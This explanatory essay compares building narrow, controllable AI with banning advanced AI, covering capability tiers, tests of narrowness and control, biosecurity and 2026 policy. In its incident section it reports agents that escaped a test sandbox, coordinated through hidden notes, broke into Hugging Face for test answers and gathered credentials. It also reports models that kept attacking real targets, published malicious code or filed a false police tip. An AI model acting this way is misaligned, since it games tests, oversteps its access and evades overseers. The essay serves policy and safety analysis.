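# Controllable narrow AI or a ban on AI: comparing two responses to catastrophic risk

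## The two responses and the risks they address

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns how to do a task from data or experience, rather than following steps that someone wrote out. Some researchers, politicians and heads of AI companies think it could lead to catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death, a lasting loss of human control over society, or human extinction. Some people who share this fear want to build only specialised systems that people can control. Others want governments to ban AI development, either entirely or above some level of capability.

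Whether building controllable narrow AI and banning AI are rival programmes depends on what the ban covers. Describing that precisely requires a few terms that people in this debate often use loosely.

### Terms

A narrow, or specialised, AI system does one task or a small family of tasks. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins, and its maker, Google DeepMind, would have to retrain it before it could do anything else. A general-purpose system such as ChatGPT can do many unrelated tasks, from writing a poem to correcting a spreadsheet. Developers create both kinds through training, in which a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system scores well. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) points out that engineers cannot read those numbers and work out what the system will do. Aguirre is a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit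 that campaigns on AI risk.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction. For example, a coding agent told to repair a fault in a program reads the files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail, without a person approving each step. A system is controllable if people can predict it, correct it, restrict it and switch it off, and it does not resist. A car's satellite navigation is clearly controllable, since the driver can see the route, ignore it or turn the system off.

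Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most mental work. For example, a single AGI system could take over the desk jobs of a lawyer, an accountant and a chemist. Aguirre defines it as high autonomy, generality and intelligence combined. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across most mental work, such as a system that could out-plan an entire company or government. President Trump said in September 2026 that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" "makes it sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Researchers and campaigners still use the older meaning.

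Tool AI is AI designed for a person to direct, and it lacks at least one of high autonomy, high generality and high capability. A tool can therefore be general, such as a chatbot that answers questions on any subject but never acts on its own.

### The dangers

Loss of control means that a system does things its operators do not want and cannot stop. Aguirre argues that superhuman AI would have every incentive to improve itself further, and that people cannot control what they can neither understand nor predict.

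People with bad intentions can misuse a capable AI even if it is obedient. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes people abusing the company's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. The larger fear is that people will use AI to make weapons. Researchers have already used AI to develop new viruses, as Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) reported.

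War could start before anyone finishes building the feared system. A state that believes a rival is close to a decisive military advantage has a reason to strike first, and Aguirre expects that major powers would respond.

Seizing power becomes easier when the people at the top no longer need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers. In Aguirre's version, a handful of giant companies absorb much of economic life, then either take over governments or fall under their control.

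Mass unemployment would follow if firms could buy most mental work more cheaply from machines. It is not a catastrophe in the same sense as the other risks, but many people would lose income and bargaining power at once, which makes a seizure of power harder to resist.

Specialised AI addresses some of these risks better than others. It helps most with loss of control, because a program that only predicts protein shapes lacks the ability to scheme. It does much less to prevent misuse, since a narrow biology model might still help someone design a pathogen. Aguirre observes that many of the dangers would remain even if engineers learned to make advanced AI reliably do what people want. An argument based on loss of control therefore does not cover unemployment or concentrated power.

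### The range of positions

Four positions cover most of the ground.

| Position | Narrow AI | Today's general-purpose models | AGI and superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted development | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Specialised AI only | Allowed | Not built | Not built |
| Capability ban | Allowed | Allowed if below the stated level | Prohibited |
| Full ban | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

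The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues for unrestricted development. His 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", quoted in California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, calls AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone". Trump also leans against international limits. Roll Call reported that at the United Nations in September 2026 he attacked a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described its development as a race that the United States is winning.

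A company can adopt a policy of building only specialised AI immediately, without anyone's permission. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the idea its most developed technical form, describing advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single agent. But the policy binds only those who adopt it, and one competitor that builds AGI defeats its purpose. This is the obvious reason to add a law, and Aguirre proposes hard legal caps on the computation that goes into AI, alongside a programme to build tool AI.

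People who favour a capability ban typically praise specialised AI while warning about superintelligence. ControlAI, a British non-profit, says in its *Campaign Statement* that specialised AIs "boost growth, innovation, and public services", but that superintelligence would compromise national and global security. More than 100 UK parliamentarians support the campaign. The Labour MP Alex Sobel, who introduced a bill that ControlAI drafted, told parliament that AI promises "vast benefits for science, medicine and the UK's prosperity" but that superintelligent AI "is different", as reported in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. In the United States, Representative Greg Casar, who co-wrote a similar bill with Senator Bernie Sanders, said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs.

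It is hard to find a prominent person who has called for a literal ban on all AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, provided the slogan "Shut it all down", but he was referring to large training runs. The closest measure in effect may be the moratorium on building AI data centres that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in 2026, which Dharna Noor described in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. A halt to construction affects protein models as well as chatbots, but the sponsors presented it as a way to allow time for federal rules.

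Choosing between narrow AI and prohibition is necessary only if the prohibition is a full ban, which would outlaw even the protein predictor. A capability ban is mostly compatible with narrow AI. The two approaches still differ over the general-purpose models already on sale. A strict believer in specialised AI would give up ChatGPT, while many capability bans would allow it, depending on where the drafters set the limit.

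### From tool AI to the call for prohibition

The idea of building tools instead of agents entered this debate in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One objection, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps is a tool in this sense. It plans routes far better than a person does, but it pursues no goal in the world and only displays a route for the driver, who decides what to do.

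Karnofsky's definitions, quoted in *Tools versus agents*, distinguish tools from agents quite precisely. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely consequences and the alternatives. If someone asked a tool for a way to prevent human suffering and the calculation turned up two plans, to kill everyone or to cure all diseases, a person would read both plans before anything happened.

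This proposal was about how a system operates and said little about how broad its abilities should be, so it is related to today's "specialised AI only" approach but distinct from it. A lasting objection, reflected in the title of the later essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, is that there is steady pressure to let the tool act by itself.

Calls for a ban came later. In March 2023 an open letter asked for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yudkowsky declined to sign because the letter asked for too little. In his reply, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he argued that governments should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs, because he was so certain that continuing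 them would end in catastrophe.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the argument in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Statement on Superintelligence, published the same year, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. According to a commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, the signers included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the most-cited computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and over 800 other prominent figures. The statement's demand was narrower than the one in Yudkowsky's article because it applied only to superintelligence and not to less capable AI.

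### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a fuller account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could attack software, running them with reduced safeguards on isolated virtual computers. In May, during earlier training runs, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving notes for one another in shared internal software. Two weeks later, one of them found a way through that software to the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. The managers who handled an outage in July did not understand what it meant. Their repairs happened to erase the notes, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Over the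 next few days they entered Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. They ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an intruder.

The agents' motive was trivial. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most agents had already got the answer by cheating, but they kept going because they wrongly believed that the grading program required more. The intrusion did not improve their scores. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot".

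The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records of 141,006 test runs. It found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Staff had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, so the models did not have to break out. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached several hundred rows of data at a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

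Anthropic at first judged these to be closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. In September it reported a fourth case, from January, and withdrew much of that judgement. It now blamed the models' tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and their recklessness in pursuing tasks. When researchers re-ran the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated test built to resemble the incidents, it took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

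Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing, Axios reported. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a stranger case that followed in October. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been assigned to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and perform them. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

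None of this is a catastrophe, and there is little evidence that the machines have ambitions of their own. In its four cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything. The models had instructions to attack something as part of the tests, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. OpenAI's agents are more troubling because some dropped their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords for the group. The Philadelphia model had no instruction to attack anyone.

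The operators' record of controlling their systems is poor. They did not predict what the systems would do, and Anthropic discovered its January case only in August. Every system involved was a general-purpose model working as an agent. A specialised system like AlphaFold could not have done any of this, so the incidents support the case for both specialised AI and a capability ban.

### The bills of 2026

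Politicians drew the second conclusion quickly. Sobel cited the Hugging Face break-in when he announced his bill in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*. Sanders wrote to the companies in August to demand a pause, and his office's September announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, gave the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta incidents as grounds for acting. Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The Sanders-Casar bill would also cover AGI, because *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as starting where AI matches human performance across a broad range of tasks.

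The AI industry prefers the word "pacing". More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to pace development, and Anthropic says it supports a coordinated and verifiable effort.

Neither bill is likely to pass soon. The British government will not back Sobel's bill, though it is exploring narrower measures, as Patricia Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Bills from individual members rarely become law without government support. The American bill is at odds with the Trump administration and a Republican Congress. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, shares its premise and praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously, but he asked for "a more measured approach".

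## Deciding whether a system is narrow, controllable and safe

Any rule that allows specialised AI but prohibits something stronger needs a way to tell the two apart. A system can be narrow, controllable or safe without having the other two properties, though people in this debate often use the words interchangeably. A chatbot that only answers questions is easy to control but far from narrow. A self-driving car does a single job, but its passengers have little chance to correct a mistake at speed. Software that designs poisons on request could be extremely narrow and fully controllable but still unsafe.

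An assessor has to find out separately how many tasks the system can do, whether people can control it, and how much damage it could do while obeying the person using it.

### Aguirre's three circles

Aguirre draws the three properties in his definition of AGI as overlapping circles, and uses them to sort AI systems of every kind. He defines each property fairly exactly:

- A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars and financial trading bots qualify. Image classifiers do not.
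- Strong generality means a wide scope, including tasks that nobody trained the system to do, and an ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 has it and AlphaFold lacks it.
- Strong intelligence, or capability, means matching human experts at whatever the system does best. A general system has to do this across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold qualifies and Siri does not.

Risk rises as a system combines more of the three properties. Aguirre is least worried by systems with only one, such as a bot that bids in auctions, and most worried by systems with all three. He bases his tiers of regulation on this. The tiers refer to a "safety case", which is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use.

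| Tier | System | Needed before training | Needed before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use, possibly a safety case |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, and a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |
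| 4 | Anything above a fixed limit on computation | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Tier 4 is the only outright prohibition, and countries could lift it by agreement. Systems in the triple overlap need a licence. Aguirre nevertheless says the gate to the triple overlap must stay closed, and the licence's conditions are so hard to meet that in practice it would work as a ban for some time. He hopes developers will eventually prove mathematically that, for example, a person can always switch a system off. When he wrote in March 2025, such proofs worked only for quite short programs and simple properties.

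The test has two weaknesses. First, the properties come in degrees, so someone must decide what counts as "strong", and Aguirre admits that pushing hard on one property tends to raise the others. Second, the test ignores the subject a system works on. A model that predicts protein shapes and a model that gives expert advice on viruses could both be capable, narrow and passive, and so fall in tier 1. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive.

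### How to test for narrowness

Marketing is poor evidence of scope because a company can sell a "specialised assistant" built on a general-purpose model. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that the training method is better evidence. Developers usually train a task-specific model on examples paired with correct answers, such as old loan applications marked to show who repaid. They train a general-purpose language model by hiding words in a vast collection of text and having the model fill the gaps. Developers have no particular use in mind at that stage, and the resulting model can then translate, summarise or write code.

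The training method also affects how easily someone can retrain the system for other work. To give a task-specific model a new job, developers usually rebuild it from scratch. A general-purpose model needs only fine-tuning, a further round of training on new examples, which developers can do without knowing how the original was made. Wang and colleagues still class a model as general-purpose after someone has fine-tuned it for a single task. By that standard, an airline's customer-service bot built on a general-purpose model is not narrow, even if it only answers questions about flights.

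An assessor would start by listing the tasks that the developers intended and testing the system on many others. The assessor would then give an outside team a limited budget to retrain the system for other tasks. If the team fails, the system will stay narrow, but if a week of fine-tuning is enough, whether it stays narrow depends on who holds the model.

### How to test for control

Aguirre wants claims of control to come with a guarantee, meaning a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe the number. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish such figures, for example the average time between failures.

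The error rate of a narrow system is fairly easy to measure. Developers set aside some of their data before training, run the finished system on it and count the errors. Anyone else with the same data can repeat the test. Wang and colleagues point out that this method fails for general-purpose models. There is no single task to score, and the same model behaves differently depending on how people prompt it, fine-tune it and connect it to other software. It is much easier to demonstrate control of a narrow system, though being narrow does not by itself make a system controllable.

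The longer a system acts without supervision, the more likely it is to make an error. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *n* steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*. In Aguirre's example, a system that is 97% reliable at each step completes a 20-step task correctly only about half the time. At 100 steps, the same system succeeds about one time in twenty. An assessor should therefore record how many actions the system takes between human checks and which of those are irreversible. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), failures by agents can do more harm than those of other systems because people have fewer chances to step in.

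Tests of correction and shutdown have to involve some conflict with the task. An assessor can interrupt the system halfway through a job, withdraw a permission it is using, or order it to stop just before it finishes. Anthropic's re-run of the Mythos 5 incident, in which the model mostly carried on, was close to this kind of test.

A perfect test record is limited evidence that a system will always stop on command. If it stops in all 1,000 trials, the usual statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. An agent that receives a million stop orders a year could still ignore about 3,000 of them. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and the incidents of 2026 happened partly because developers had misjudged the conditions of their tests. A protein predictor doesn't need these trials because it takes no further action after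 returning a predicted shape.

### How to judge the potential for harm

To judge harm, an assessor has to assume that the system works perfectly and consider the worst person likely to use it. Wang and colleagues suggest tracing a "risk chain", the series of steps that leads from a harmful intention to damage. For a biological weapon, the chain runs from an idea to a genetic sequence, to a live organism, to growing and testing it, and to its release. Each step has obstacles, such as a lack of training, money, materials or laboratory equipment. The assessor then works out which of these obstacles existing laws depend on and whether the AI system weakens those obstacles.

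Whether a system is safe depends on who has access to it. In their review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) expect lone actors to gain mainly information and troubleshooting help, though their lack of laboratory skill still limits them. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment. Insiders can get around the checks that stop everyone else. States already have most of what they need, so AI helps them relatively less, but even a small improvement could matter more because they have the laboratories to use it.

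How a system is released also matters. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, nobody can recall it. Aguirre advises regulators to assume that users will remove any safeguard they can.

Harmlessness is therefore less stable than narrowness. A model that is harmless today could become dangerous if the missing equipment became cheap, even without any change to the model.

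### Where regulators draw the line

The European Union's AI Act gives special duties to providers of general-purpose models, which it describes as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. That is hard for a developer to check, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler sign. A model is probably general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing, and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

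The guidelines are not legally binding, and the Commission allows exceptions in both directions. In effect, it uses the amount of computation as a first filter and then decides by the range of tasks a model can do. A weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is not general-purpose, because it generates no language and does only one kind of work. A speech transcription model trained with the same amount of computation meets both parts of the criterion, but the Commission still excludes it if it can only do transcription well.

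The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy", and Wang and colleagues would limit its use further. They want governments to regulate what people do with AI. The same model can write children's stories, draft legal briefs and check code. These uses raise different problems, but a rule that applies to the model can only refer to things like its size. A compute limit can catch harmless climate models and miss programs that spread false information but need little compute. It can also encourage evasion, as happened when the EU regulated crops made with one genetic technique. Seed producers turned to radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations, and the results may be no safer.

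They would accept a rule based on a technical proxy if a rule about uses is demonstrably impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself; and the proxy rule's benefits outweigh its harms. Their model is nuclear safety, where regulators cannot wait for a meltdown before they act. They think catastrophic risk from general-purpose AI is of the same kind.

This is a reasonable defence of compute limits for large general-purpose models, but it does not extend to specialised ones. According to Aguirre, AlphaFold needed about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. A limit low enough to cover a dangerous biology model of that size would also cover a lot of ordinary software.

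### Five systems classified

The table applies the three sets of questions to five kinds of system. The tiers follow from Aguirre's definitions, although he did not classify all five himself.

| System | Narrow? | Controllable? | Potential for mass harm | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Yes | Yes. It returns a shape and stops. | Low alone, higher alongside design software | 1 |
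| Weather model | Yes | Yes. Forecasters can compare every forecast with the actual weather. | Very low | 1 |
| Chatbot with no access to other software | No | Mostly. A person reads each answer before acting, but developers cannot predict every answer. | Moderate, through help to a malicious user | 2 |
| Coding agent | No | Partly. It takes many steps between checks and may work around restrictions. | High, through attacks on computer systems | 3 |
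| Military targeting system | In purpose, yes | It depends on how much time and information the human reviewer has. | High, even if it obeys every order | 1 if it only recommends targets, 2 if it can fire |

A coding agent built on a leading model belongs in the triple overlap because it works alone for many steps, can do unrelated tasks and matches experts in several fields. Companies already sell such agents, which is a problem for anyone who wants to adopt the tiers as written. Aguirre lists "advanced coding assistants" as an example of tool AI, but that description only fits a program that suggests lines for a programmer to accept, not one that edits and runs files for hours. A developer could move the agent back to tier 2 by making it wait for approval at every important step, though this would make it less convenient.

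The targeting system exposes the opposite fault in the tiers. Of the five systems, it has the most direct connection to killing, yet it gets one of the lower ratings. The tiers are most useful for judging the risk of losing control, and much less useful for judging what a government or a criminal might do with an obedient machine. European law does not fill the gap, because the AI Act exempts military systems.

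### Borderline cases

Assessors who agree on the principles can still disagree about particular systems. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play many different games, counts as strongly general in Aguirre's scheme, but the European Commission puts a model that only plays chess or video games outside the general-purpose category. Both classifications make sense because Aguirre is asking whether a system can learn new tasks, while the Commission is asking whether other companies will build products on it.

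Biological foundation models are harder to classify. Their developers train them on large protein or genetic datasets, and other scientists then adapt them to many different problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts them as general-purpose because they can do such varied scientific work within their field. Most would not count as general-purpose under the Commission's criterion, since a DNA sequence is neither ordinary language nor an image. A policy of building only specialised AI could therefore permit or exclude them depending on which definition it used, and they are among the specialised models that most concern biosecurity experts.

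The Commission treats code as a form of text, so writing only code does not make a model specialised. This seems sensible, because a program can operate almost anything connected to a computer. Aguirre notes that a self-driving car needs extensive knowledge of the real world to drive reliably enough, even though driving looks like a single task.

Combinations of components cause the most trouble in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how general-purpose agents can now operate specialised scientific software, and Chan and colleagues found that the software around a model can give a system abilities that the model itself lacks. Two components could therefore pass an assessment separately but fail it when combined. It is sensible to assess the whole product as people will use it, including every tool it can reach.

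### Harm from narrow, obedient systems

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) describes the best-known demonstration that a specialised tool can be dangerous. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug company, had accepted an invitation to speak about the misuse of AI at an arms-control conference in Switzerland. Its researchers had spent decades trying to improve health and said they had never considered misuse. To prepare, they set their software to favour toxic molecules instead of rejecting them.

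King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that the software generated 40,000 molecules within hours, including a known nerve agent and new molecules that appeared even more toxic. Nobody made any of them, so the exercise didn't show how many would have worked or how hard they would have been to produce. The software was narrow, did exactly what its operators told it to do, and stopped when they had finished, so neither more control nor less generality would have made it safer.

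Biological design has since advanced a long way. Scientists have used AI to design proteins that bind to chosen targets, and whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Chan and colleagues report that laboratory tests of those genomes produced 16 working viruses. They also report that no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish, with experimental proof that it works. A new sequence can be harmless. To make a dangerous pathogen, a designer would have to combine the abilities to reproduce well in people, spread between them and get past their immune systems.

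Laboratory work remains an obstacle, although experts dispute how large it is. In a randomised study of 153 people, access to mid-2025 chatbots did not significantly improve beginners' success at laboratory tasks related to making viruses. In a 2026 study of work done entirely on computers, beginners with AI help were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. According to one later analysis, researchers have exaggerated the importance of hands-on skill. The evidence so far gives more reason for concern about groups that already have a laboratory than about amateurs without one.

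The biology research gives reason to qualify Wang and colleagues' claim that general-purpose AI poses a risk of catastrophe that task-specific AI does not. A specialised design tool could contribute to a catastrophe if a skilled team used it. A general-purpose model adds help for people who lack that skill, including help with running the specialised tool.

Military systems raise the problem differently because they are meant to cause harm. The main recent case is Maven, a targeting system made by the American software company Palantir. The United States used it in the war on Iran that began in February 2026, and Newsweek reported in November that it helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike during the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance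 on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

Outlook India reported in September that Palantir denies its software was responsible and says there is no evidence it was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, which would make it a specialised product containing a general-purpose model. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

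The public evidence is not enough to establish who or what caused the deaths. The data may have been wrong before any software processed it, in which case a human analyst might have made the same mistake. To find out, investigators would need to know what the system recommended, how old its information was and how long the reviewing officer spent on it. At a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, a reviewer could do little more than approve each recommendation, unless many officers were working in parallel.

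A single strike, however terrible, is smaller than the catastrophes this debate is mainly about. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how obedient weapons might cause one. In its scenario, rival states put huge fleets of drones in charge of their borders and program in the conditions for attack. Leaders tighten those conditions during negotiations to look tough. One small violation sets off an automatic response, which meets the other side's conditions for attack and sets off a larger one. The leaders could try to reverse the process, but doing so is difficult and makes them look weak at home. Every drone follows its instructions, and almost everyone dies. The scenario is a story, with no estimate of how likely such a war is, but no step in it requires a machine that disobeys or can do many different tasks.

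### Access controls as an alternative to a ban

Many people who study these dangers respond that society can manage specialised systems without banning them. Urbina and colleagues suggested that developers keep drug-discovery models on their own servers, where they can control how outsiders use them, and that the field set up a hotline for reporting misuse. They did not ask for an end to AI in drug discovery. Google DeepMind already limits AlphaProteo, which designs proteins, to selected researchers.

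Biology also offers a second checkpoint. A design is harmless until someone turns it into physical material, usually by ordering synthetic DNA, and the companies that make DNA can screen those orders. Chan and colleagues favour several layers of protection of this kind, with stricter duties for more dangerous capabilities, so that one failure does not lead to disaster. This would let vaccine researchers keep the tools that a full ban would take away.

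Few developers have put the controls in place, which is the weakness of the argument. One survey cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Another study examined 57 of the most advanced tools and judged 23% of them to have high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5%, or eight tools, were fully open source, so anyone can download them.

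The technical safeguards are also fragile. The developers of Evo 2, a model that generates DNA sequences, excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data. Other researchers fine-tuned the model on such viruses and recovered a modest ability to analyse the one that causes Covid-19. DNA screening has often relied on similarity to known threats, but AI can design sequences that work like a known threat and look quite different.

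Access controls are better than a ban for most biological tools. They address the danger directly, whereas a capability ban on AGI would leave all of these tools legal. Governments would have to require the controls before release, because no one can recall a model once people have copied it.

Access controls do not solve this problem for weapons, because they keep out only unauthorised users, and the officers who operate a targeting system are authorised. Governments that want to reduce the danger need rules about use, such as a minimum time for human review, a limit on how old the intelligence can be and a ban on firing without approval. An army can adopt such rules alone, but it will be reluctant to slow down unless it can check that its opponents have done the same.

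## Building specialised systems and keeping them specialised

A specialised system stays specialised only while something limits it. The limit may be its training data, its training method, the job developers give it, a mathematical proof or a company's promise. Some of these limits are much easier to remove than others.

### Models trained on one kind of data

The simplest way to build a narrow system is to train it on only one kind of data, such as records of past weather. Developers fix the form of the input and the output, then train the model to turn one into the other. A weather model takes in temperature, wind and pressure and predicts the same quantities for a later time. It cannot write an email, because it was never trained on text and has no way to produce it.

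Such models are still improving. In June 2025 Google DeepMind released AlphaGenome, which predicts how changes to a DNA sequence affect the activity of genes. The company reports that the model matched or beat the best earlier models on 24 of 26 tests of this skill.

Further training can widen a model's abilities, as it did when researchers trained Evo 2 on the human viruses that its developers had left out. That made the model more dangerous within biology but did not turn it into a general-purpose system. An easier way round the limit is to connect the model to a broader system. A general-purpose agent that can call a protein model, read the result and request the next calculation can use all of the protein model's skill without being limited to proteins, even though the protein model has not changed.

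### Drexler's services

Drexler's proposal, comprehensive AI services, is to get broad abilities from many bounded systems working together. Agents are one product among many, and some services develop new services. Suppose a city wants a bridge. One service would propose designs, others would calculate loads and costs, and a separate one would look for flaws. Engineers would then choose a design and order the work. No service would need a long-term goal or the power to hire a builder.

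Each service is limited by its task and by the information and resources that people give it. Drexler does not limit what a service knows. Broad knowledge of the world improves a translation system, for example, and he considers it compatible with a safe focus on one task. A service could therefore contain a general-purpose model, which Wang and colleagues would not call narrow.

Together, the services could reach what Drexler calls a superintelligent level. A capability ban meant to allow specialised AI might therefore fail to cover the whole collection if it tested one model at a time, or prohibit it if it tested the complete product.

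Someone could remove the limit by putting the services under a single automated planner. Drexler acknowledges that advanced services could make dangerous AGI agents easier to build and help people with bad intentions. He also wants more research on how to stop a collection of services from starting to behave like an agent.

Drexler is more confident about preventing collusion between systems, which he regards as fragile and easy to disrupt. The OpenAI incident is some evidence against this, since the agents soon resumed contact after a repair cut it off. But they were working on the same test with shared software, which made cooperation easy. Drexler has in mind a more varied set of systems, some of which check the others.

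Because he describes how a whole industry might develop, there is no single system whose results could prove him right or wrong.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero wants to build a "Scientist AI" that answers questions on any subject without pursuing goals. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues trace agency to a system's available actions, its pursuit of goals and its intelligence. They want to limit the actions and the goals while making the system as intelligent as possible.

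The core of the design is a Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user enters a statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and gets 0.05.

Before training, software labels measurements, the outputs of computer programs and mathematical proofs as facts, and everything else as a record of what somebody said. If a blogger wrote that a vaccine causes headaches, the data would show only that the blogger wrote it, and the Predictor would have to estimate whether it was true. The Predictor would learn to explain the blogger's words rather than imitate them as an ordinary language model does, which should make it less likely to pick up the ambitions and deceptions in human writing.

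LawZero would also never reward the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. It illustrates the danger with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. A system has a similar incentive if developers reward it for correctly forecasting events it can influence. LawZero would score the Predictor only against a fixed set of data, so steering events would not improve its score.

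Ordinary software around the Predictor decides whether to release each answer. It asks the Predictor how likely a specified harm is if the answer goes out, and how likely the same harm is if it does not. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, compare the two with log-odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that number. The software withholds the answer if

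log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld) ≥ *α*,

where the designers choose *α*. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 30% risk of harm from answering. Suppose the risk would be 1% without an answer. The odds of harm would then rise about 42-fold, a difference of 3.7 in log-odds. If *α* were 1, the user would get no answer.

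Bengio and colleagues prove that the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most *C* × *R*. If a vast number of Predictors were created at random and grouped by how inaccurate they are, *R* would be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would require many errors that all hid the same danger, and *C* to be small because nothing in the training rewards such errors.

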